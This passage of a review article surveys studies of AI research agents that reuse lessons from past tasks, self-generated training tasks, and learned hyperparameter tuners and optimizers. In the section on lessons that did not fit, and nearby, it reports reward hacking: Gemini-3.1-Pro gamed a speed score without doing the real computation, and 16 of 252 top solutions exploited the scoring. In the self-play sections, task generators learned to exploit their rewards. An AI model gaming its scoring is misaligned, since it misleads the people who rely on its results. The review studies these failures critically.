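Six of the seven models scored higher on average with their experience. LongCat-2.0 gained the most, at 0.145, while Claude Opus 4.7, the strongest model overall, gained 0.036. Kimi-K2.7-Code lost 0.013 on average because a few of its unfinished versions scored zero, but experience helped it on 17 tasks and hurt it on 10.

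The benefit often came from not repeating mistakes. GPT-5.5, for example, had already found that one way of sorting numbers scored poorly, and the copy without that experience tried it anyway. But experience can also preserve a wrong conclusion. DeepSeek-V4-Pro abandoned a strong algorithm after measuring a slow time in one attempt. The copy with this experience stayed with a weaker method, while the copy without it tried the algorithm, implemented it correctly and did better.

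This is good evidence that search memory is useful, but the test may slightly overstate its value because the second copy also had to work with code that no longer had its comments.

### Carrying lessons to a different task

For the test on new tasks, Li and colleagues chose one source task from each of four groups. Each model wrote a short file of lessons from its best run on each source task. It then attempted 19 other tasks, three times each, using the lessons from that task's group. The table shows how much each model's scores changed compared with three runs without lessons.

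| Model | Change in average score | Change in best score |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +0.093 | +0.071 |
| GPT-5.5 | +0.063 | +0.022 |
| GLM-5.2 | +0.040 | +0.067 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | +0.001 | +0.038 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | −0.017 | +0.003 |
| LongCat-2.0 | −0.021 | −0.046 |

Kimi-K2.7-Code's average score also rose, but its best score did not. LongCat gained more than any other model from experience with the same task, but its own lessons made it worse on new tasks.

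DeepSeek's improvement seems to come mainly from fewer failures. Its lessons were mostly about checking the task's rules, verifying results and undoing changes that made things worse. Without these lessons, 13 of its 57 runs scored zero, and with them none did. Raising those 13 scores to about 0.41 would account for the whole gain of 0.093. Careful checking is useful across problems, but it doesn't show that DeepSeek had become better at choosing what to try.

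#### Lessons that did not fit

Some lessons failed because the agent applied them where their conditions didn't hold. On its source task, Opus 4.7 had learned to use caching, which stores answers for a program to reuse. It then spent six rounds adding caches to a program that measures how many single-character edits separate two pieces of text. Most of the inputs were different, so the program had few answers to reuse and the caching only slowed it down.

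In a more worrying case, Gemini-3.1-Pro drew a general lesson from its source task about satisfying a test without doing the intended work. It then used that lesson to game the score on a new task, making a program look faster without speeding up the underlying calculation. Its best score on that task rose by 0.62. Without that increase, Gemini's average change in best score across the 19 tasks would have been about −0.03 instead of +0.003.

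An accurate experiment record would not prevent this, because the trick did raise the score. The agent would need other evidence that the result was not what people wanted. Among the 252 best solutions from the full evaluation, Li and colleagues found 16 that exploited the scoring and only three that used a new approach. An agent that learns from high-scoring solutions may therefore learn from more tricks than new approaches.

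#### Whose lessons, and in what form

The short lesson files worked better than complete records. When Li and colleagues gave three of the models all the files from the source task, the average score was 0.007 lower than with no experience. With their own lesson files, the same models gained 0.035 on average. Writing the lessons probably helped by separating a few useful points from a lot of irrelevant detail.

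Both models also did better with their own lessons than with the other's. GLM gained 0.040 with its own lessons but lost 0.012 with LongCat's. LongCat lost 0.021 with its own lessons and 0.049 with GLM's, even though GLM was the stronger model. This casts doubt on the idea that research agents could learn quickly by pooling their experience, although Li and colleagues tested only one pair of models.

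### Agents that keep everything

Qin and colleagues studied longer sequences of tasks. In their persistent condition, the agent kept its conversation, code and results from one task to the next, while in the reset condition it started each task without them. They tested five agents on nine families of tasks, including forecasting, finding formulas that fit data, and predicting categories from tables. Each family had three to five related tasks, usually limited to 30 minutes each.

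Their main measure rewards finding good solutions early:

$$U = \frac{1}{B}\int_0^B r_{\text{best}}(t)\,dt,$$

where $B$ is the time limit and $r_{\text{best}}(t)$ is the best score on hidden test data by time $t$, or zero if the agent has no valid solution yet. Suppose two agents both reach a score of 0.8 and never improve on it. If one gets there after 6 minutes and the other after 15, their values of $U$ are 0.64 and 0.40. They differ by 24 points on a 100-point scale, even though they finish with equally good solutions.

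| Agent | Minutes to first valid solution, persistent / reset | Gain in $U$ | Gain in $U$ without the wait for a first solution | Gain in final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 9.5 / 18.7 | +21.3 | +1.5 | +0.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.7 / 16.3 | +20.9 | +6.6 | +7.6 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 7.7 / 11.1 | +7.5 | −0.3 | −0.9 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 6.1 / 8.5 | +6.1 | −1.1 | −0.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 8.4 / 9.2 | +3.0 | +0.5 | +0.2 |

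Persistence raised $U$ for all five agents, mostly because they produced a first valid solution sooner. When Qin and colleagues measured $U$ from each agent's first valid solution onward, only Sonnet kept a large advantage, which came from a better first solution. After they also subtracted the first solution's score, persistence no longer helped any agent.

The reset agents had mostly caught up by the deadline. The persistent agents' average lead in best score was 24.0 points after a quarter of the time, 15.7 after half and 1.2 at the end. Only Sonnet clearly finished with better solutions, and most of its gain came from two of the nine task families. It gained 41.2 points on finding formulas and 18.5 on energy forecasting, but about 1.2 on average across the other seven. Persistence also cut Sonnet's share of failed attempts from 30.7% to 7.7%.

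Qin and colleagues ran most of these comparisons only once. When they repeated the GPT-5.6-Sol comparison, its gain in $U$ varied by up to 7.1 points, more than the 6.1-point gain in the table. The large gains for Kimi and Sonnet are therefore much stronger evidence than the smaller ones. Final scores varied by less than a point, so there is little sign that persistence changed them for the other four agents.

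The benefit did not keep growing with more experience either. In a separate test, GPT-5.4 attempted the same weather-forecasting task after two, four or six earlier tasks. Its first solution was better than a fresh agent's by 3.6, 5.5 and 5.3 points respectively, but its final solution was slightly worse than the fresh agent's in all three cases. Each length was run only once, so this is only weak evidence about how quickly useful experience accumulates.

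### Does the content of the lessons matter?

To separate the effect of lessons from the effect of reused code, Qin and colleagues used the insight cards introduced earlier. On a sequence of energy-forecasting tasks, every agent began each task in a fresh session with no old code. Each agent received cards from earlier tasks in the sequence, cards from an unrelated sequence, or no cards.

If $S$ is the final score, the total benefit of relevant cards has two parts:

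$$S_{\text{relevant}} - S_{\text{none}} = (S_{\text{relevant}} - S_{\text{unrelated}}) + (S_{\text{unrelated}} - S_{\text{none}}).$$

The first part is the benefit of lessons about similar tasks. The second is the benefit of having any cards at all, which might just remind the agent to check its work.

| Agent | Relevant cards compared with none | Due to relevance | Due to having any cards |
|---|---|---|---|
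| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +14.7 | −0.2 | +14.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | +5.0 | +0.2 | +4.8 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | +0.3 | −3.2 | +3.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | +0.2 | +1.0 | −0.8 |

Unrelated cards helped Sonnet as much as cards from similar tasks did, so its 14.7-point gain is not strong evidence that it learned from similar tasks. Li and colleagues had no control with unrelated lessons, so some of the gains from their lesson files may also have come from having sensible advice of any kind.

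The result doesn't rule out judgment that carries over between problems. In the examples that Qin and colleagues print, the unrelated cards also came from forecasting tasks, on subjects such as health and currencies, so they could have contained good general advice about forecasting. Comparing them with cards of the same length but no useful advice would have helped to settle this. The test also covered only four tasks per agent.

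Relevant cards improved the first solution for three of the four agents, by 2.6 to 5.9 points compared with unrelated cards. In a solar-power task, an agent using OpenAI's Codex read that a repeating pattern plus a correction had worked before. It checked the new data, found that the pattern repeated every 288 steps instead of 96, and adjusted the method. Its first solution had an error of 0.54, compared with 1.41 for the agent with unrelated cards. The final errors were much closer, at 0.41 and 0.48.

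### Anchoring on old lessons

The same kind of card can make an agent commit too early to a familiar method, which is called anchoring. On another energy task, Sonnet had 21 relevant cards, including one that described a closely matching dataset and the best method so far. It used that type of model and produced a valid solution in 9 minutes, with an error of 0.588. With 21 unrelated cards, it took 21 minutes but explored more widely and reached an error of 0.543. With no cards, it reached 0.538.

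Even a sound lesson can have this effect. Opus 5 once spent a whole task on a large experiment and had nothing to submit at the deadline. It wrote itself a rule to produce a valid solution within the first three minutes, before any tuning. On a later task it followed the rule, trained a simple model on part of the data and made only two valid submissions. It scored 0.978, while the reset agent made eight valid submissions and scored 0.998. Other programs were using the same machine, so the rule may not explain the whole difference. But Opus would probably have done better if it had produced a simple solution first and then used the remaining time to try more ambitious ones.

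### Reconciling the two studies

Li and colleagues found that lessons raised several models' final scores on new tasks, while Qin and colleagues found a clear gain for only one agent. The longer time limits in Li and colleagues' study are unlikely to explain the difference, because when Qin and colleagues gave GPT-5.6-Sol 15, 30 or 60 minutes on one family of tasks, the benefit to its final score shrank as the limit grew.

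The form of an agent's earlier experience probably matters more than the amount. Most of Qin and colleagues' persistent agents, which kept everything, finished no better than reset agents. Li and colleagues also found that complete files from an earlier task did not help on average. The larger gains came from short lessons the model had written for itself.

The gain from experience also seems to depend on how often an agent fails without help. DeepSeek and Sonnet each had the largest gain in final score in their study, and experience helped both avoid many failed attempts. Opus 4.7 and Opus 5 were already strong and gained almost nothing on average. GPT-5.5 fits this pattern less well, since it was one of the better models without lessons and still gained 0.063.

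Neither study shows that experience made an agent better at choosing experiments, because the same model also wrote the code and may have improved at that instead. The agents also had little experience to learn from. Li and colleagues carried lessons from one task to another, and the longest sequence in Qin and colleagues' study had seven tasks.

Unlike LM2LM, both studies also left the models' weights unchanged. An agent may ignore or misuse a note in ways that training could correct. *Don't Forget What You Just Learned* (2026) stores lessons from an agent's mistakes in small sets of extra weights. Lessons from easy tasks in GAIA, a test for general-purpose assistants, helped the agent on harder ones. A similar experiment with a long sequence of research tasks and a separate model to write the code would be a much better test of whether agents can build judgment over time.

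## Systems that set their own research tasks

An agent needs many varied problems to learn general judgment, and people have not written enough of them. An agent that practises on one problem can learn just the answer, as Si and colleagues' proposer did with the two changes it proposed most often, and with a few similar problems it can learn whatever they have in common. General habits help an agent more than a memorised recipe only if the next problem may be quite different.

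Human-written collections of research tasks are small. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) lists several, each with 7 to 20 tasks. Every task needs data, a starting program and a scoring method that is hard to cheat. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of training environments, concludes that building them by hand severely limits their number and variety. Several groups have therefore had language models write the tasks as well as solve them.

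### How a system sets its own tasks

A task generator, usually a language model, writes a candidate task. A program checks that the task runs and that answers to it can be scored. Another model, the solver, attempts the task several times, and the system uses its success rate to estimate the task's difficulty. The system discards tasks that are too easy or too hard and trains the solver on the rest. It often trains the generator too, to write more tasks of useful difficulty. The process repeats, and tasks that were too hard become useful as the solver improves.

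In small coding experiments, *Survive or Collapse* (2026) found that removing the check on new tasks made training collapse irreversibly, whatever the rewards. A task generator can also learn to pass the check. In *Explorer-Zero* (2026), the share of proposed tasks that passed rose from about 45% to 80% during training, although the solver may still learn little from a task that passes.

A simple measure of how much a solver can learn from a task is

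$$L(p) = p(1-p),$$

where $p$ is the solver's success rate. This is the variance of a result that counts as 1 for success and 0 for failure. If every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails, all the rewards in the group are equal, so group-relative training has nothing to reinforce. The table compares this measure with the reward for the generator in Absolute Zero, a system described below.

| Success rate | Learnability, $p(1-p)$ | Absolute Zero's reward |
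|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.09 | 0.90 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 90% | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 |

The success rate is only an estimate. If the solver can do a task 10% of the time, it still has a 43% chance of failing eight times in a row, and the system would then discard a useful task as impossible. More attempts would reduce this error, but in research each attempt may involve hours of experiments. *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* (2026) replaces the attempts with a probe, a small predictor that estimates a task's difficulty from a model's internal activity.

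### From obstacle courses to Absolute Zero

The idea is older than language models. In the early 2000s Jürgen Schmidhuber explored a pair of agents, one of which invents questions for the other to answer. POET, a 2019 system from Uber's AI laboratory, evolved obstacle courses together with the simulated walkers that crossed them. It kept new courses that were neither too easy nor too hard, and it tried out walkers from one course on others. Some walkers trained this way learned to cross courses that direct training could not solve. But a system can produce endless trivial variations of the right difficulty, so OMNI, in 2023, used a language model to pick out the learnable tasks that people would probably find interesting.

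*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to reasoning. One language model both writes and solves puzzles about short Python programs. In each puzzle, the model has to work out a program, its input or its output from the other two. Python runs each proposed program to check that it works, avoids unsafe packages and gives the same output twice. When writing a puzzle, the model sees some of its earlier ones and is told to write something different. It started with only one example, a program that returns its input unchanged.

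The table shows the average scores of a model with 7 billion weights on human-written tests.

| Version | Coding | Maths | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 52.0% | 27.5% | 39.8% |
| Full method | 55.2% | 38.4% | 46.8% |
| Generator not trained | 54.8% | 36.0% | 45.4% |
| Generator not shown earlier puzzles | 54.4% | 33.1% | 43.8% |

The model improved by 10.9 points in maths, although all its training puzzles were about code. This is good evidence that practice on self-written tasks can improve performance on other kinds of task. Some of the gain may have come from drawing out abilities the model already had, since the standard instruction-tuned version of the same model scored 37.0% in maths.

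Training the generator added only 1.4 points of the 7-point overall gain, while showing it earlier puzzles added 3. So variety seems to have mattered more than teaching the generator to aim for the right difficulty. The reward may partly explain why training added so little. Zhao and colleagues say that moderately difficult tasks should earn the most, but their formula gives the highest reward to the hardest tasks that the solver ever gets right.

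### Tasks of equal difficulty can differ in value

Two tasks with the same success rate may teach quite different skills. *CompassPlay* (2026) therefore rewards the generator for tasks that would help the solver with a chosen set of reference problems. Training on a task changes the solver's weights in some direction, the gradient. If $g$ is the gradient for a new task and $g_{\text{ref}}$ the gradient for the reference problems, the reward is

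$$r = \frac{g \cdot g_{\text{ref}}}{\lVert g \rVert\,\lVert g_{\text{ref}} \rVert}.$$

It is 1 if both would push the weights in the same direction, and 0 if the directions are unrelated. With 32 maths problems as the reference, a model that practised on coding tasks scored 1.5 points higher in coding and 2.7 points higher in maths than with Absolute Zero's reward. The maths gain is uncertain because the standard deviation between repeated runs was as high as 2.9 points. A single run that trained only the solver scored 48.0% in maths, about the same as the 47.7% average with Absolute Zero's reward, which supports the earlier finding about the generator.

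The generator can exploit this kind of reward too. In a second experiment, on proving theorems, it had access to the reference theorem. By the 75th round, 96% of its eligible tasks were close copies of that theorem. Multiplying the reward by a measure of novelty reduced the copying.

Rewarding difficulty alone also goes wrong in long training. Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, trained a model to prove 3,323 theorems in Lean, a language whose proofs a computer can check. For each unsolved theorem, the generator wrote an easier, related one. When its reward depended only on the solver's success rate, over 80% of its theorems ended up with needlessly complicated either-or conclusions. These theorems were hard enough to earn a reward but didn't help the solver prove the original ones.

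Bailey and colleagues fixed this by multiplying the reward by a score from another copy of the model, which judged whether each new theorem was relevant and clearly stated. After 200 rounds, their 7-billion-weight solver had proved more of the theorems than a related 671-billion-weight model could in four attempts at each. But the judge's standards came partly from the researchers, who had read through the theorems from a long trial run and adjusted its instructions to penalise the flaws they noticed.

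### Generated research tasks

Machine-learning research is harder to turn into practice tasks, because each one needs a dataset and a working experiment. In *ML-AutoResearch*, Cai, Saeidi and Behl (2026) had GPT-5 propose 1,000 topics and find a real dataset for each topic that needed one. GPT-5 then wrote the starting program and the scoring code, and repaired or rewrote any task that failed to run. This left 555 tasks. GPT-5 reliably improved on the starting program in 175 of them, sometimes did in another 185, and never did in the remaining 195.

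Cai and colleagues trained smaller models to imitate about 17,000 of GPT-5's attempts at practice tasks. The trained models scored 6% to 9% higher on MLGym, a set of human-written research tasks. On MLAgentBench, another such set, the largest model's normalised score rose from 0.13 to 0.42, though scores varied a lot between runs. Copied answers are unlikely to explain these gains, because few practice tasks resembled the test tasks. The trained models also proposed better settings at the first attempt when tuning the training recipe of a small language model. A first proposal reflects skill at choosing experiments more directly than a final score does, although the models may have picked up what GPT-5 already knew about such settings.

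Imitation limits what a model can learn from the tasks. Training worked best when Cai and colleagues kept only the attempts that beat the starting program. But this filter removes the 195 tasks on which GPT-5 never beat that program, which are the ones from which a model might learn something it couldn't learn from GPT-5.

In *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning instead, and made it practical by using very small datasets. Language models turned 60 existing Kaggle tasks into 848 new ones with 50 to 200 examples each. For example, they might turn a task about recognising animals into one about grading road damage, then write a program that draws the images and labels them by a hidden rule. The average running time of a solution fell from 196 seconds to 14.

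The table shows results for the largest model, which has 30 billion weights. An agent program is the software that manages the model's attempts.

| Test | Agent program | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLE-Bench Lite, medal rate | ReAct, also used in training | 13.6% | 27.3% |
| MLE-Bench Lite, medal rate | AIRA | 18.2% | 27.3% |
| MLE-Bench Lite, medal rate | AIDE | 13.6% | 13.6% |
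| MLE-Dojo, score against human entrants | MLE-Agent | 29.1 | 38.6 |
| MLE-Dojo, score against human entrants | AIDE | 26.0 | 28.7 |

The best medal result amounts to three extra competitions out of 22. Part of the improvement came from producing more valid entries. With AIDE on MLE-Dojo, the share of valid entries rose by 17.7 points but the score rose by only 2.7. The model clearly learned something from the tasks that carried over to real competitions, but there is little sign that it learned to choose better approaches. Tiny datasets could also teach it to favor the wrong methods, because the best method for 100 examples is often a poor one for a million.

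#### Practice on published papers

In *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026) start from questions that researchers have already found worth asking. They remove a figure of results from a published paper, and the agent has an hour and a seventh of one GPU to run an experiment that reproduces those results. A language model grades each attempt, partly on whether the experiment tests the paper's claim. Few of the original experiments would fit into an hour, so the agent has to exercise one part of research judgment, designing a smaller experiment that still tests the same claim.

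Falck and colleagues' agent, Faraday, has 27 billion weights and can hand its programming to Codex, a coding agent that runs on the much larger GPT-5.5. They trained Faraday on 242 tasks from machine-learning papers and tested it on 68 from papers that apply AI to other sciences. It beat both Claude Opus 4.8 and Codex working alone on 60% of the test tasks. Because Faraday could use Codex, better programming is a less likely explanation for this result than for those of the Kaggle studies. However, the same kind of judge graded both training and testing, so Faraday may have partly learned the judge's preferences. Human experts did also rate Faraday higher on attempts where the judge had favored it.

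### A community of agents without a score

*Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (Du and Chung, October 2026) tested agents that chose their own research directions and had no score to guide them. Six agents, running on three companies' models, worked in a simulated research community named Station. They designed experiments, left the programming to a coding assistant, and published papers for each other to read. Their weights didn't change, so anything they learned was recorded only in their notes and shared papers.

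Du and Chung gave Station and other systems the main questions of three recent papers, without the findings or internet access. One question was whether an agent trained to play a box-pushing game forms plans. Station's reports recovered 62.7% of the papers' findings on average, compared with 14% to 21% for the other systems, which had at least as much time for experiments. The systems differed in their models and ways of working, so the community itself may not explain the gap. The models could also have seen some of the findings in training, though a finding counted only if the report gave experimental evidence for it.

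More time in the community added little. The agents had already recovered 61.2% after a third of the run.

Two rules were meant to stop agents from abandoning hard questions. A supervising agent made each of the other agents keep to its chosen direction for at least 60 rounds, and every 50 rounds each agent reviewed its own work from the viewpoint of an outside expert. Without these rules, recovery on the box-pushing question fell from 75.8% to 57.9%.

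One review prompt is about whether the agent has a distinct research taste or just follows trends such as a leaderboard. Du and Chung do not analyse the answers, so their study doesn't settle the question. The agents' behaviour on one task suggests that they favour work they can measure. When asked how a type of neural network represents time, they often tried to improve its memory performance, which they could score, and largely neglected to explain how it forgets. Station recovered only 41.9% of the findings in the paper behind that task. This is the streetlight effect, the tendency to search where it is easiest to look.

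The agents' choice of questions was also weak by human standards. One of the box-pushing paper's authors rated 24 of the agents' proposals that went beyond the paper's findings, and gave 18 of them 1 or 2 out of 5 because they focused on minor details. This is one person's opinion on one topic, though the rater knew it well.

### Learnable tasks and important ones

These results give some support to the objection that a self-set curriculum teaches what a system can score and learn, which may not be what matters. The problem is worse in open-ended research. The review *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (2026) points out that difficulty is hard to define there without a measure of success, and it warns that generators tend to favour tidy, familiar tasks.

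One reply is that practice tasks don't have to be important. The puzzles in Absolute Zero were useless in themselves, but training on them improved the model's maths. An agent can also practise designing and interpreting experiments on trivial problems, so the reply is a good one for those skills. It is much weaker for choosing problems, because the training doesn't distinguish trivial questions from important ones.

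Another reply is to tie the tasks to something people already care about, as Bailey and colleagues did with unsolved theorems and Falck and colleagues did with published papers. Both methods worked fairly well, but people had chosen the theorems and papers. Such tasks may help an agent find useful steps towards a known goal, which is a valuable part of research, without teaching it which goals to adopt. A language model that judges how interesting a goal is could extend the approach to new goals, but its standards would come largely from human writing, which learning from experience was supposed to improve on.

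Judging difficulty is still part of choosing a problem well. Researchers look for questions that are neither trivial nor hopeless with the tools they have, and a generator trained on success rates practices this directly. To test whether it learns anything about importance, researchers could ask experts to compare its research questions with those the same model produced before training, without telling the experts which are which.

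## Transfer of learned priors in hyperparameter tuning and learned optimizers

Researchers were training systems on the results of past training runs well before language-model agents existed. Some of these systems choose values for a fixed list of hyperparameters before a new run, and others replace the optimizer, which decides how to change a network's weights. Both jobs are much narrower than research. But researchers have tested these systems on many tasks outside their training data, and those tests are the longest-running evidence on whether experience with training runs carries over to new ones.

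### How Bayesian optimization chooses a trial

Bayesian optimization is a standard way to tune hyperparameters when each trial takes a lot of time or compute. If $f(x)$ is the accuracy a network reaches with hyperparameters $x$, the aim is to find the $x$ with the highest $f(x)$ in as few trials as possible.

The method starts with a prior, a probability distribution over the functions that $f$ might be. The usual choice is a Gaussian process. It has a mean function $\mu(x)$, which gives the expected score at each setting, and a kernel $k(x,x')$, which gives the covariance between the scores at two settings. Similar learning rates tend to give similar scores, so a trial of one is informative about the other. After a first trial at $x_1$ with score $y_1$, the prediction for any setting becomes

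$$\mu_1(x) = \mu(x) + \frac{k(x,x_1)}{k(x_1,x_1)+\sigma^2}\,\bigl(y_1-\mu(x_1)\bigr),$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise. If the trial does better than expected, the predictions for similar settings rise. The uncertainty about them also shrinks.

The program then rates every candidate, often by adding an uncertainty bonus to the predicted score, as Ko and colleagues did when choosing which programs to run. It runs the highest-rated candidate, updates its predictions and repeats.

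A bad prior can make tuning slower than trying settings at random. Experts set good priors from experience with similar problems, and most of the research below tries to learn such priors from data.

### Reusing earlier tasks

The simplest way to use an earlier task is a warm start, which begins the new search where the old one ended. *Warm Starting CMA-ES for Hyperparameter Optimization* (2020) tested this with a search method that keeps a bell-shaped distribution over promising settings. Reusing the final distribution from the old task worked best when the two tasks were the same. When the new task's best setting was far from the old one, methods that ignored the old task did better, because the reused distribution was too narrow around the old best setting.

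Later methods are designed to limit this damage. *Hyperparameter Learning via Distributional Transfer* (2018) uses the measured similarity between datasets to choose which old results to rely on. *TransBO* (2022) shifts weight from the old tasks to the new task's own results as trials accumulate. With enough trials, it should do no worse than a search that starts without any history, but this is little help to a laboratory that can run only a few.

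### A worked example with twelve tasks

Suppose a tuner can choose among nine learning rates, from 0.00001 to 0.1. On ten past tasks, the best rate was 0.001 four times, 0.0003 three times, 0.003 twice and 0.01 once. The tuner tries those four rates in that order, then the other five in random order. For simplicity, assume a trial shows only whether its rate is the best.

The eleventh task resembles the first ten, and its best rate is 0.0003. The tuner finds it on the second trial. Without the history, it would try the nine rates in random order and need five trials on average, so the history saves three trials.

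The twelfth task uses a very different network, and its best rate is 0.00001. The tuner wastes four trials on the familiar rates and then needs three more on average to find the right one. That makes seven trials, two more than it would need without the history.

Tasks like the first ten take two trials on average, the same as the eleventh. If a share $q$ of future tasks is like them and the rest are like the twelfth, the average saving is

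$$3q - 2(1-q) = 5q - 2$$

trials per task. The history is worth using if more than 40% of future tasks resemble the old ones. The table shows how often the tuner would find the best rate with a limited number of trials.

| Trials allowed | No history | History, similar task | History, unlike task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | 40% | 0% |
| 3 | 33% | 90% | 0% |
| 6 | 67% | 100% | 40% |
| 9 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

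The history can help or hurt a great deal when the tuner has few trials, but it makes no difference when the tuner can try every setting. A Gaussian process would recover faster on the twelfth task, because scores improve as the rate falls and it would use that trend to choose its next trials.

### HyperBO

*Pre-trained Gaussian processes for Bayesian optimization* (Wang, Dahl and colleagues, 2021) introduces HyperBO, which fits the mean function and kernel of a Gaussian process to results from past tasks, then runs ordinary Bayesian optimization on the new task. To test it, Wang and colleagues collected about 50,000 training runs on 24 tasks involving images, text and proteins, which took roughly 12,000 machine-days. Each run used different values for four optimizer settings, including the learning rate.

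The main test excluded every past task that used the same dataset as the new one. HyperBO still matched the best competing method's best result at least three times as fast on average, measured in trials. The final results differed much less. On one ImageNet task, the better version of HyperBO reached 22.53% error after 100 trials, compared with 22.64% for Bayesian optimization with a prior that experts had tuned by hand. So the learned prior mainly saved trials, much as earlier experience mostly helped Qin and colleagues' agents start sooner.

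HyperBO also needed many results from past tasks. With only four per task, every method that learned from past tasks did worse than the hand-tuned prior. One version of HyperBO was clearly ahead with about 100 results per task, and another needed about 200. With 23 past tasks, 100 results each means about 2,300 training runs to learn a prior for just four hyperparameters.

The number of different tasks matters too. Wang, Dahl and colleagues analyse a simplified case in which all tasks come from the same Gaussian process and the past tasks have a result for every setting. With $N$ past tasks and $t$ trials on the new one, the learned model's variance is on average

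$$\frac{N-t}{N}$$

times what it should be. With ten past tasks and five trials, it would be half the correct value, so the model would be overconfident. Many results from each past task can reduce this problem if scores vary smoothly with the settings.

HyperBO also did well on HPO-B, a benchmark with 16 groups of tuning tasks for older kinds of models, but it showed negative transfer there. In four of the groups, versions that fitted the past tasks better tended to find worse settings on new ones, though the relationship was close to zero in one of the four. All the methods that learned from past tasks also did better overall with at most 100 results per task than with the full data, which Wang, Dahl and colleagues take as a sign of redundancy and noise in the benchmark. An agent that keeps every experiment record could have the same problem.

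### OptFormer and written descriptions

HyperBO requires every task to have the same hyperparameters. According to Google's blog post *OptFormer* (2022), earlier methods generally had this restriction and rarely used the written descriptions that came with the data. Chen, Song and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Learning Universal Hyperparameter Optimizers with Transformers*, removed the restriction by turning each tuning history into text. They trained a model with 250 million weights on about 750,000 histories from Google's internal tuning service, averaging 300 trials each, and on many more they generated from public benchmarks.

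Each history begins with a description such as "convnet on cifar10", the measure of success, and the name and range of each hyperparameter. The trials follow, written as whole numbers on a scale up to 1,000. The model, OptFormer, learns to predict both the next setting a tuning algorithm would try and the score that setting would get.

Imitating existing algorithms did not beat the best of them. OptFormer did better when it proposed 100 settings and chose the one with the highest expected improvement,

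$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max(y - y^*, 0)\right],$$

where $y$ is the predicted score and $y^*$ is the best score so far. This version beat all the other methods on both sets of test tasks. Choosing among random settings by the same rule also did worse, so OptFormer needed good proposals as well as good predictions. LM2LM divides the work between a proposer and a predictor in a similar way.

Chen and colleagues also tested which training histories helped most on the HPO-B benchmark. Tasks from HPO-B itself helped more than Google's much more varied histories, which helped more than artificial functions. Training on all three worked best, so less similar experience still helped. Removing the descriptions and the hyperparameter ranges made the version that used predictions significantly worse. This is early evidence that a description of the new problem helps a model apply its experience.

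This work predates today's language models. *GRPOformer* (2025) also processes the tuning history with a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, but is trained with GRPO.

### Optimizers that learn from training runs

A learned optimizer takes over a more basic part of training. The simplest hand-designed optimizer changes a network's weights $w$ by

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \alpha g_t,$$

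where $g_t$ is the gradient, which shows how the error would change with each weight, and $\alpha$ is the learning rate. A learned optimizer replaces $\alpha g_t$ with the output of a second, usually very small network:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - U(g_t, s_t; \theta).$$

Here $s_t$ holds other information, such as averages of past gradients, and $\theta$ stands for the second network's own weights.

Researchers find good values of $\theta$ by meta-training, which means using the optimizer to train many networks and adjusting $\theta$ according to how well those networks perform. A common method makes small random changes to $\theta$, trains networks with each version, and moves $\theta$ towards the versions that did better. This takes a lot of compute because testing a change to the optimizer can require a whole training run.

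In the largest attempt, Metz, Harrison and colleagues (2022) trained a learned optimizer called VeLO on a huge variety of automatically generated tasks. Training took about 4,000 TPU-months (a TPU is one of Google's AI chips). On 83 small test tasks, VeLO trained every network faster than Adam, the most widely used optimizer, even though the researchers tuned Adam's learning rate for each task and didn't tune VeLO at all. VeLO was more than four times as fast on about half of the tasks.

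The test tasks were similar to those in meta-training. On less familiar tasks, Metz and colleagues found three main weaknesses:

- VeLO fell behind on models with more than about 500 million weights and was unstable on a language model with 8 billion. Its meta-training had included few models even 5% as large as the first figure.
- Its relative performance declined as training approached 200,000 steps, the longest it had practised on, and kept declining beyond that.
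- It did worse than Adam at reinforcement learning, which was not in its meta-training. In one test, a simulated four-legged robot learned only to stand still.

### The dispute over VeLO

*Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?* (Rezk, Antoniou and colleagues, 2023) compared VeLO with five hand-designed optimizers at default settings on four larger tasks from a public optimizer benchmark. The table gives four of the scores for reaching a target quickly, where 1 means an optimizer was the fastest on every task.

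| Optimizer | Target on training data | Target on validation data |
|---|---|---|
| Adam | 1.00 | 0.24 |
| NAdamW, a variant of Adam | 0.36 | 0.49 |
| NAdam, another variant | 0.24 | 0.00 |
| VeLO | 0.19 | 0.71 |

VeLO was slow to reach the training targets, although it had learned to reduce training error. It did better on validation data, perhaps because it fit the training data less closely. Some of these networks were starting to memorise their training data, and a looser fit can then improve results on new data.

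They also disputed the claim that VeLO needs no tuning, because the user has to enter the planned number of training steps. When they entered the number that would fill the time limit, VeLO reached one of the four training targets. With three quarters of that number, it missed that target and reached a different one.

Metz and colleagues had reported better results for VeLO on six tasks from the same benchmark, but they compared it only with Adam. Four tasks are too few to establish how well VeLO performs in general. In both studies, though, it performed best on tasks like those it was meta-trained on. This weakens the case for using so much compute on meta-training, which is only worthwhile if the optimizer works on new problems.

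### Cheaper training and better transfer

Later researchers improved transfer with far less computing. Thérien, Joseph and colleagues (2024), in *μLO*, used a rule that adjusts the size of each update to the width of the network. In the hidden layers, it divides the update by the number of inputs to the layer, so a layer with 8,192 inputs gets updates one eighth as large as one with 1,024. (The same kind of rule helps people reuse learning rates across model sizes.)

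One version of the learned optimizer was meta-trained for about 100 GPU-hours, only on simple networks that classify images. On the widest test networks, which included language models, it had an average rank of 1.6 among six optimizers after 5,000 steps. AdamW, a variant of Adam, averaged 3.8, and the same learned optimizer without its rule for handling network width averaged 5.2. The version with the rule also remained stable in training runs 25 times as long as any in its meta-training. However, AdamW's settings came from narrower versions of the test tasks, so tuning it at full size might have reduced the gap.

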